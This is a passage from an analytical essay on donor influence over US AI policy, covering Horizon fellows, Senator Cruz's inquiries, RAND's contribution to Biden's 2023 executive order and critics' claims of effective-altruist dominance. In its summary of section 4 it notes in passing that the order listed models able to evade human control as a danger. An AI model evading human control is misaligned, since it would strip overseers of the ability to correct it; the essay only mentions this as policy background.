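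David Skaggs, the former ethics official, was more concerned with disclosure. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, used a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

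The comparison is a good test of consistency but weak evidence of masking. Open Philanthropy and Horizon had both named fellows online. Senators must also file a public report when a privately paid fellow starts, every quarter after that, and when the fellow leaves. The Senate Ethics Committee's form for this, *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), requires the fellow's pay and the sponsoring organization's name, but not the names of the sponsor's funders. A senator could therefore complete it correctly by writing "Horizon," and readers would have to learn about Moskovitz's funding elsewhere. Skaggs had identified a real gap in disclosure, but it was in the Senate's form and applied to every sponsor with its own donors.

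Fellows must disclose their own finances only if their pay is above a threshold, which was $150,160 in 2025. That is more than the 2027 base salary of an ordinary Horizon fellow but less than that of a senior fellow.

Horizon replied that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagree about them. Levine said that Horizon's founders had begun the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement." Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. He mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and one who helped run the government's free COVID test program.

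A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, when the fellowship was still its own program, complicates the reply about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy told applicants that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts." It also said that the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold "any particular worldview or affiliation." By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had the wording about shared interests.

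The document did not require applicants to agree with the funder, and an interest in catastrophic risk is not a position on licensing or any other policy. But people who shared the funder's concerns could tell from it that they were welcome, which would tend to attract them even if the interviewers were neutral. Records of who applied and who succeeded would show how much this mild form of selection mattered. The evidence on the fellows is thin but favors Horizon. The Washington Examiner reported that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation, and counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

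The congressional offices mostly answered a different objection, that outsiders were making their decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy and senior aides always supervised the fellow. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had only a limited role in AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether the fellow was helping with his licensing plan. Rounds's office did not respond.

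### Cruz's questions about borrowed staff

Senator Cruz's letters of July 2024 went to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), all in the executive branch, where the IPA does apply. His argument in the NSF letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) began with the 2023 executive order, which gave agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House had announced in April 2024 that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days and had hired 150 people into AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work and suggested that it might have been staff on loan from outside groups.

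That was a reasonable question, but the numbers do not show that outsiders did the work. Cruz himself listed other ways agencies could have met the deadlines, such as pausing projects or giving existing employees more work. His evidence that donors were shaping policy came from newspapers, chiefly Bordelon's article and the New York Post's story about Moskovitz paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. The letters therefore do not independently confirm those reports. Cruz also concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, although Moskovitz is an investor and donor, not an AI company.

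His complaint about record-keeping was stronger. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to OPM. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found advantages in the program but warned that OPM "does not have complete and accurate data" on its use, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Scoop*. It concluded that OPM did not know how often agencies used the program. The public can look up at least the name of the sponsor paying a Senate fellow, but nobody has a complete list of the people on loan to agencies. The lack of a list makes concealment easier, but it does not show that anyone concealed anything.

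Cruz asked each agency to name everyone working there under the IPA or a similar program, with their duties and a copy of any required agreement. These records would show who paid whom and for what. He set a deadline of July 15, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. His staff had already approached the NSF but, he wrote, had not received a response. The Washington Examiner returned to the letters in April 2026 and reported no answers from the agencies. Cruz's office did not respond to the Examiner's questions.

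According to the NSF letter, the agency had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions, which weakens Cruz's description of the program as free labor. A borrowed employee can thus cost the government a good deal, and whether a private donor pays depends on the individual agreement.

### What the Buchanan documents show

One such arrangement became public in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner reported on records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While a senior White House official, Matheny had used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a cybersecurity and AI project at CSET, to help with AI policy. Georgetown University, CSET's parent, continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

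Moskovitz's money supported CSET, but because of the reimbursement, taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay while he worked at the White House. His case therefore differs from that of a Horizon fellow, whose salary comes from donors. The documents do show that Matheny, a senior official, hired someone from his former organization. He presumably knew Buchanan's work and views. People often hire former colleagues for that reason, and such hiring is also a way for a small circle to fill several government posts.

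The Washington Examiner connected the appointment to Anthropic through export controls. Buchanan helped design limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. But Anthropic's later support does not show that it asked for the policy, and many people concerned with national security wanted the same limits. The newspaper acknowledged that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated his opinions. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that President Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts.

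### Other donors' fellows

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI, was paying for government staff before Horizon existed. In March 2022 Politico reported that more than a dozen people in the White House science office had been his associates and that his charity had indirectly paid two of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*. The office's former general counsel said that efforts to have Schmidt's foundation pay other staff had raised significant ethical concerns. Winters (2022) noted in *Playing Both Sides* that these links added to Schmidt's already considerable influence over federal AI policy.

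In January 2023, Grassley asked about fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, had placed through a program with more than 20 backers, including Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Futures reportedly could not fund IPA positions itself because it was a limited liability company. Grassley quoted an internal email, first reported by Politico, in which a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for an appointee. That appointee spent six weeks as a fellow and then became the science office's acting chief of staff.

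The email shows officials treating the donor, rather than the intermediary nonprofit, as the source of a named person's salary, which is better evidence than anyone has produced about Horizon. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt. The two arrangements look alike from outside, but no comparable message has linked Moskovitz or his staff to the placement of a particular Horizon fellow.

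In December 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that AI companies were also paying for congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress for 50 years, had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the program to the association's head over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies to contribute. The fellows were at work by October. Heinrich and Rounds each took one, although they already had Horizon fellows. Like Open Philanthropy, the companies said they had no part in choosing fellows.

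The programs also overlapped, since Horizon gave the association $150,000 to help start the AI cohort. IBM was helping to pay for Senate staff around the time one of its executives told Politico about a "cabal" against open-source AI. Stretton objected to the companies' fellows for the same reason as to Horizon's, comparing them to bank-funded staff on the Banking Committee.

TechCongress did more to avoid such conflicts. Reid Hoffman provided its first funding, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate donations and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he considered it a "red flag" if an applicant wanted to work only on AI. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, by contrast, had one fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook. Zach Graves, who runs a right-of-center technology policy group, thought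 this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

| Program | Known funding | Funder's stake in AI | Where fellows worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Good Ventures, 39% of recorded grants in 2022–24; other donors | Moskovitz held Anthropic shares | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| Federation of American Scientists | More than 20 backers, including Schmidt Futures | Schmidt invests in AI companies | White House science office, other agencies |
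| AAAS AI cohort | Five technology companies, about 35%; foundations, nonprofits and individuals | The companies sell AI or the chips for it | Six Senate offices |
| TechCongress | Philanthropies; Hoffman at the start | No corporate donors by 2023 | Congress |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | Google and Facebook, for one fellow each | Both develop AI | Two House offices |

Horizon was unusual in focusing on a few technologies that its first funder regarded as potentially catastrophic. Similar programs existed before it, and at least one had closer commercial ties.

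### Influence without persuasion

Congress takes these fellows because it lacks staff. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed." Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation that recommends Horizon to donors, cites Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Moore argued that knowledgeable fellows help lawmakers resist industry lobbyists, whom he had relied on when he worked for a congressman.

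In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly assist legislators who already agree with them, instead of buying votes or changing minds. Legislators don't have time to pursue all their goals, so free research, drafting and political intelligence for one goal help them get further with it. A fellow whose salary someone else pays is almost the same kind of subsidy.

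A simple version of their reasoning, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a senator's office has 100 staff hours a week for technology policy and splits them between catastrophic AI risk (A hours) and everything else (B hours). Suppose also that its priorities lead it to maximize A^0.1 × B^0.9. With only its own staff, it will choose A = 10 and B = 90.

Now a fellow arrives with 40 hours a week that are useful only for A. If the office could spend all 140 hours as it liked, it would choose A = 14 and B = 126. But it can't put the fellow's hours into B, so the best it can do is move all its own staff to other subjects:

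A = 40, B = 100.

Work on catastrophic risk has quadrupled, although the senator's interest in it has not changed. The effect would be much smaller in an office that already divided its time equally between the two subjects. It would go from 50 hours on each to 70, because it would move 20 hours of its own staff's time from A to B. A specialist fellow therefore changes an office's work most when the office had been neglecting the specialty.

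On this account, the replies from Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices address only part of the problem. A senator can make every decision, supervise the fellow closely and still produce more AI legislation than he would have without one. This can happen even if the fellows don't share the donor's opinions. By recruiting specialists in AI and biotechnology, Horizon makes it cheaper for Congress to work on those subjects, even if it takes no position on any bill. A program like TechCongress, which looks for generalists, leaves the office more choice over which subjects to work on.

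The example gives less support to the complaint that fellows crowd out work on present harms, since the hours for other subjects rose too. But Venkatasubramanian was worried about congressional attention, which is scarcer than staff time. He told Bordelon that Congress gets "one shot" at a technology before moving on. Extra staff do not create extra hearings or floor time, and a bill that is ready first may take the place of one that is not.

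The theory also predicts that subsidies will go to allies. Horizon's matching process could produce that result without any instruction from a donor, because fellows approach offices that interest them and offices choose fellows they find useful. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana may be an example. While he had a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. He later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Many effective altruists favor export controls, but so do many Republicans who worry about China, and Banks may have needed no persuading. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Even if the fellow did help, Banks might have introduced it anyway. Comparing offices that took fellows with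 similar offices that did not would be a better way to assess whether fellows make such a difference.

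## Emails and recordings about Biden's AI order

Two leaks from 2023, both concerning RAND, give more direct evidence of what people tried to do than grant records and staff lists, which mostly show only who was in a position to influence the government. One is an email in which a researcher shared a plan to license advanced AI. The other is a recording of an internal meeting about the 2023 executive order.

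### The licensing email

On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. He attached a detailed licensing proposal and wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties." He added that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet." Politico quoted the email that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the contents and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private "because it was not yet final."

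People often keep drafts private because they are unfinished, but this one had already gone to some 40 congressional staffers, who could act on it whether or not it was final. Alstott also asked recipients to withhold his name, and the draft being unfinished only partly explains that request. He may not have wanted reporters to quote wording he might change, or he may have preferred not to be the public face of a licensing campaign. RAND did not keep its interest in the policy secret. Within months, Matheny recommended licensing in the Washington Post and to the House Science Committee.

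The email is weak evidence of coordination. Alstott was sharing information, which is the loosest form of coordination, and the recipients belonged to a different billionaire's network. The published phrases contain no division of tasks or instruction from a donor. Politico pointed out that Open Philanthropy granted RAND more than $5 million in the same month. But the proposal was detailed and had reached 40 staffers by April 19, so work on it probably began before RAND could have spent that money.

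What the staffers did with the proposal is unknown. By October, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put licensing into a legislative framework. Without the staffers' names, nobody can check whether any of them worked for either senator. Sam Altman had also been urging Congress to adopt licensing.

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19. Politico reported that his message "landed with its intended audience," quoting Senator Mitt Romney's remark that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." *Advanced Technology* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of the hearing, shows that Romney had placed himself among those "more terrified about AI" before any witness spoke. He also listed proposals he had already heard, including testing new models before release and tracking powerful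 chips. The chair, Senator Maggie Hassan, was also more worried than hopeful. Two of the three witnesses came from RAND and CSET, which had Open Philanthropy money, but they were addressing senators who already shared their concern.

### The RAND recording

In December 2023, Bordelon reported on a recording of an internal RAND meeting that touched on the executive order. Senator Cruz relied heavily on that article in his September 13, 2024, letter to Matheny, which is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped draft it. He also cited Politico's finding that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which covers safety and security.

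Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" this, which is an odd description because outsiders learned of the remarks from a recording. However, an executive who wanted to hide the work would be unlikely to describe it at a staff meeting. Matheny's acknowledgment is good evidence that RAND took part, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed, because leaders speaking to their own staff have reason to make the organization's work sound important.

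Claims about RAND's role grew as others repeated the story. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), published the day after Politico's article, described RAND's work as including "drafting the final documents." This is a stronger claim than Cruz's account of the same reporting, in which RAND supplied drafts to help the White House, because officials can rewrite or discard drafts they are given.

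### What section 4 required

Under section 4 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public health and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its examples were models that automate cyberattacks, evade human control or help non-experts make biological weapons.

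Companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president place demands on industry for national defense.

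Until the department set its own thresholds, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the main model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

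Real training runs would take longer, because clusters do not reach their theoretical maximum.

In his Senate testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott described 10^26 operations as several times more than any earlier AI system had used. If he was right, no existing general-purpose model exceeded the order's threshold when Biden signed it. Cruz nevertheless told Matheny that section 4 let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model."

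Cruz also described section 4 as a plan to control speech. The provisions closest to that description were about labeling AI-generated content. They required the Commerce Department to study techniques and write guidance, and instructed federal agencies on how to label material the government published. Other parts of section 4 covered critical infrastructure, orders for synthetic DNA and a public consultation on openly released models. The rest of the order included provisions on visas, patents, workers' rights and housing discrimination. President Trump repealed the entire order within hours of returning to office, as Fortune (2025) reported.

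### Testing the "all six" claim

Cruz's most specific evidence of RAND's influence was that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Both texts are public, so anyone can compare them.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters; told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks and reports for foreign customers only; set no security standard for clusters | Partial |
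| Make developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Used the same figure, but required companies only to report what protection they had | Partial |
| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Required companies to report their own test results; created no independent assessment and no power to hold models back | Slight |
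| A safe harbor for companies and government to share safety problems | Nothing | None |
| Identity checks on customers for gene synthesis services and machines | Created a screening framework that included customer checks; told agencies to make research grants conditional on using suppliers that follow it | Partial |
| Screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered by the same framework and grant condition, with no set length | Partial |

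Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects but contains none of the recommendations in full. Its provision on computing clusters is fairly close to the recommendation but looser. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have reached the order's threshold only if each chip could perform 10^16 operations per second, several times what the leading chips of 2023 could do.

The most important difference, in the third row, is that the order left out Alstott's independent assessment and asked only for information. Alstott compared the assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and suggested that the government could hold unsafe models until developers fixed them. That would work much like licensing, the policy he had circulated in April.

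This does not show that the White House rejected the idea. A president can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress provides, and blocking the release of a model would probably have required a new law. Officials may have wanted Alstott's whole plan and taken the parts they had authority for. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate models that might help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so stricter rules remained possible.

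The shared figure of 10^26 is better evidence of a connection than the overlap in subjects, because many people worried about biological weapons but fewer would have picked the same number. Still, it is a round number just above what the largest existing models used, which makes it a natural choice for anyone who wanted to cover only future ones. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed the order, but RAND staff may already have been helping the White House by then, so his testimony could have drawn on the draft order.

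### RAND's accounts of its role

According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson said in December 2023 that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI agenda* (2025) quoted a RAND spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers."

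Critics think this account understates RAND's role. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, quoted an AI researcher who had told Politico that RAND served as the "initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. The researcher thought this turned technical assistance into an "influence operation."

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Officials can request help and receive draft text in reply, and Matheny could tell employees about their colleagues' work without having done any of it. The two sides mainly disagree about who had the ideas first. If an official had already decided to require reports from AI developers and asked RAND where to set the threshold, RAND's answer would be technical help. If the official had asked what the order should contain and RAND had proposed the reports, RAND would be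 the initial recommender even though it was answering a request. The wording and dates of the requests would show which happened.

The statement that Matheny had no role may be accurate but incomplete. He had left the White House by June 2022, more than a year before the order, according to the Washington Examiner. Cruz names Alstott and other RAND personnel in his account of the written drafts, but not Matheny. However, Alstott's testimony built on Matheny's earlier testimony to Congress, according to a footnote. Some of Matheny's ideas could therefore have reached the White House through his staff even if he took no part in the drafting.

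Alstott's role was also ambiguous. Hassan introduced him at the September hearing as a RAND scientist and "an expert for the National Science Foundation," a federal agency. If he helped with the order on the foundation's behalf, it would be only partly right to describe his work as a think tank influencing the government.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, name everyone who had worked on the order or advised officials about it, and provide a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024). These were the right questions, and full answers would be more useful than the leaks. The rest of the letter is less careful. Cruz described Matheny as a member of Anthropic's trust, but Matheny had left it by that May. Cruz also noted that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, which tied RAND to Horizon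 more closely than their shared donor did.

### Bruce Reed's order

In the week Biden signed the order, Politico's profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* (2023) credited Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, with leading its creation, and did not mention RAND. Reed chaired a meeting on AI, scheduled three times a week, that regularly brought together the national security adviser, the head of the National Economic Council and the director of the White House science office.

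Reed's interest in regulating technology companies predated the order and had little to do with human extinction. He had worried for years about social media and children, and had helped write California's 2018 privacy law. Early in the administration, he included AI on a list of technology problems he wrote for a colleague. He told Politico that fake voices kept him up at night and that the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about homemade biological weapons.

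In spring 2023, Reed met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up in 2018. They warned him about AI systems that could find holes in computer code and imitate voices. He said the meeting hardened his views. Critics who object to Matheny's ties to CSET should, by the same standard, object to Reed taking advice from an organization he helped found.

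Other groups tried to shape the order too. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit with ties to the technology industry, said she and her allies had worked to keep the White House focused on biased algorithms. She was "thrilled" with the result. Reed's office had spent part of the summer working with AI companies on voluntary commitments, including outside testing of their models before release.

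A profile of Reed based partly on two interviews with him will tend to emphasize his role, as an article about RAND will tend to emphasize RAND's. Both accounts can be true if Reed set the aims and settled disputes while RAND and others supplied text for the parts they knew best. RAND may then have had considerable influence on section 4 and very little on the rest of the order.

### The House letter to NIST

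RAND's work on the order became more controversial when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, appeared ready to fund related research at RAND. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute to develop technical guidance. On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told House Science Committee staff that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. A committee spokesperson told Politico that there had been no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on the institute later that month, or when it briefed congressional staff on December 11.

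Three days after that briefing, the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST with the leaders of two subcommittees. They asked for a briefing on the institute's plans and spending, according to the House Science Committee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023). They also criticized AI safety research, writing that its findings were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

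The letter is stronger evidence than the leaks in one respect, because six named lawmakers from both parties signed it. But its complaint is narrower, since the lawmakers accused NIST of poor transparency and did not accuse RAND of arranging the grant. Even the claim that RAND was an intended recipient relies on two anonymous people quoted in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. One was an AI researcher, and the other worked on policy at a major technology company, which may have had its own interest in who tested AI models. The committee would neither confirm nor deny their claim, and RAND did not answer Politico's questions.

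NIST told Politico that it was exploring "a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made." It told Wired that it would respond to the lawmakers through the appropriate channels, according to a copy of Wired's story on AIPressRoom. On December 19 it publicly asked experts and companies for advice on how to evaluate AI models. It is unclear whether the letter prompted this request, or whether RAND or the other group ever received a grant. The known facts fit either an improper plan that Congress stopped or an early proposal that NIST would have opened to competition anyway.

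### What the leaks leave out

Politico reported that RAND's money from Open Philanthropy had drawn scrutiny both inside and outside RAND. A leaker who objects to a project will probably pass on the most damaging passages, and a reporter will quote the most striking of those. The published excerpts can therefore be accurate but one-sided. They do not include the replies to Alstott's email, the White House's requests to RAND or any RAND text that officials rejected.

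There are no similar leaks from the other organizations that dealt with the White House in 2023. Suppose ten of them sent draft language for the order and an employee of only one leaked the fact. Many readers would conclude that this organization had written the order, when it had only supplied some text. To judge whether RAND's influence was unusual, an investigator would need the same records from AI companies, civil rights groups and the Center for Humane Technology.

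Some of the best evidence of Matheny's intentions is public. In a 2017 talk at an effective altruism forum, which Fox News quoted, he called government jobs "low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists and said that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence." He added that people could also influence the government from outside, as contractors or think tank experts. A former Defense Department official told Fox anonymously that Matheny had gone on to "infiltrate" all these places. The talk shows that he wanted people who shared his philosophy in positions of influence, but he gave the advice to an audience under his own name. RAND's spokesperson described his aim more mildly, as "encouraging talented young people to embrace public service."

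## Interviews, policy results and the claim of dominance

Politico wrote in an October 2023 headline that the network "took over Washington." Two months later, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, it wrote that effective altruists were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. It based this claim largely on interviews. The laws and orders of the next three years are another way to test it, because a group that dominates policy should usually get its way.

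### What critics told Politico

More than half a dozen skeptical researchers in AI and biosecurity talked to Politico for the December feature. Some spoke only anonymously because they feared retaliation or losing money from EA-linked funders. Judging by the article's descriptions, between two and four did so. One of them said that people in Washington had come to take extinction risk for granted because they had heard about it so often, and had skipped the research into whether it exists. The same researcher added that frightening claims can "wow a policymaker" for two meetings, but that the policymaker then loses interest unless someone proposes a practical step.

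Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, called the funding for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the network's favor, though technology companies were also paying for them by late 2023. The companies spent more on formal lobbying, which the network had hardly begun. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, though that figure covers every subject, not only AI. Hanson had also heard that effective altruists were "having trouble getting through" because people found them arrogant and their demands too large.

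In November 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, attended a Capitol Hill screening of a film about how AI could cause a nuclear holocaust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit partly funded by a foundation that Elon Musk finances, produced the film. One of the institute's directors urged Lieu to restrict open-source models, but he was noncommittal. He told Politico afterward that he thought most people in the industry who warned of existential threats were sincere, but that "very few" were asking for rules on bias in facial recognition.

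### The Johns Hopkins grant

Nancy Connell's account of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is the most specific of the interviews, and part of it can be checked against a public document. She said that superiors seeking Open Philanthropy grants pushed work on catastrophic biological risks at the expense of other topics. The center's spokesperson replied that Open Philanthropy had not funded it "to work on existential-level risks." This reply does not contradict her account, because a catastrophe can fall far short of ending humanity.

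Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains a grant to the center of $16 million over three years. Open Philanthropy wrote that catastrophic risks were a lower priority for the center than for itself, but that the center was "open to receiving ongoing input from us." The center planned to devote about a third of its funding and staff time to those risks. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to raise the center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The grant would average $5.3 million a year, about two-thirds of the larger budget.

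The document makes Connell's account more plausible. The center depended heavily on a donor that wanted more work on catastrophes and expected to help choose projects, which gave managers a reason to press their staff as she described. This arrangement is closer to direction than anything in the published terms of the RAND gifts. However, the document does not show that managers applied this pressure, and the plan left two-thirds of the center's resources for general health security. Most of the money was also unrestricted, and Open Philanthropy argued that it would make the center less dependent on government contracts. The arrangement was not secret, since Open Philanthropy published it in February 2017.

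### The replies, and what interviews can prove

Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, rejected the charge that its members wanted to distract lawmakers from present harms. "I think those people are full of it," he said of the critics. He called them "astroturfed," meaning that what looked like grassroots activism had hidden sponsors. His evidence was that billions of dollars had gone into what he called "woke" politics. The critics make the same argument from funding, and his version proves no more than theirs. Hammond also said that Washington could address near-term and existential risks together, yet he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI.

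Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that its concern with catastrophe was not "a dismissal of all other research." He recalled that people had called its work on pandemics speculative before COVID. He argued that evidence about disasters that have not yet happened is bound to be limited, and he acknowledged real disagreement among experts. These are good reasons to fund research on catastrophes, but they do not answer Connell's complaint about the effect on other research when one donor pays for so much of this kind.

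All these witnesses had a stake in the dispute. Researchers who study present harms compete with the network for attention and sometimes for money, while Berger was defending his own organization. The anonymous researchers are more credible in one respect, because they were criticizing a source of their own funding. But readers cannot check whether they had other grievances, such as a rejected grant proposal.

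A larger problem is that nobody counted the people who disagreed with the critics. Suppose 200 researchers worked at organizations with Open Philanthropy money. A reporter looking for critics could find ten if 5 percent of those researchers felt pressure to emphasize catastrophe, and a hundred if half of them did. An article quoting seven critics would look much the same in both cases. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some researchers felt this pressure, but poor evidence of how common it was. A survey of grantees' staff would be better evidence of that, as would a comparison of what organizations published before and after their first grant.

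### Did catastrophic risk crowd out other concerns?

Lieu's experience shows an imbalance in lobbying, but the network may have added advocates for one subject without taking any away from another. To show crowding out, critics would need evidence that present harms received less attention than they would have without the network.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks into steps one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step: ChatGPT led to the investment, and the investment led to fear of extinction. It also questions whether more investment must mean less attention to harm, but concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation while promoting self-regulation.

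Experiments on public opinion also count against the argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In the first study, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely. In the second study, ratings of how serious immediate harms would be did fall by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in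 the third study.

These participants could worry about two things at once without giving anything up, but a congressional committee that holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes in a review of the research that the experiments leave open possible effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

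Evidence from government is mixed. Representative Valerie Foushee, a senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October 2023 that the debate tended to become "fixated" on existential risks, which she called "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction." Senator Cory Booker and Vice President Kamala Harris also objected to the emphasis on extinction. Foushee evidently thought existential risks were crowding out other issues, but such prominent opposition is hard to reconcile with dominance.

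Some policies that critics linked to the network also covered present harms. The 2023 executive order addressed discrimination and workers' rights. The licensing plan that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced that September applied to powerful general models and to models for "high-risk situations (e.g. facial recognition)," as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The best-known licensing proposal in Congress therefore included the subject that Lieu heard so little about.

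State governments do not seem to have been preoccupied with danger of any kind, even if alarm about catastrophe had taken over the debate in Washington. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that the reports emphasized benefits over risks and usually discussed risks briefly and without much detail.

### What the groups wanted in 2023

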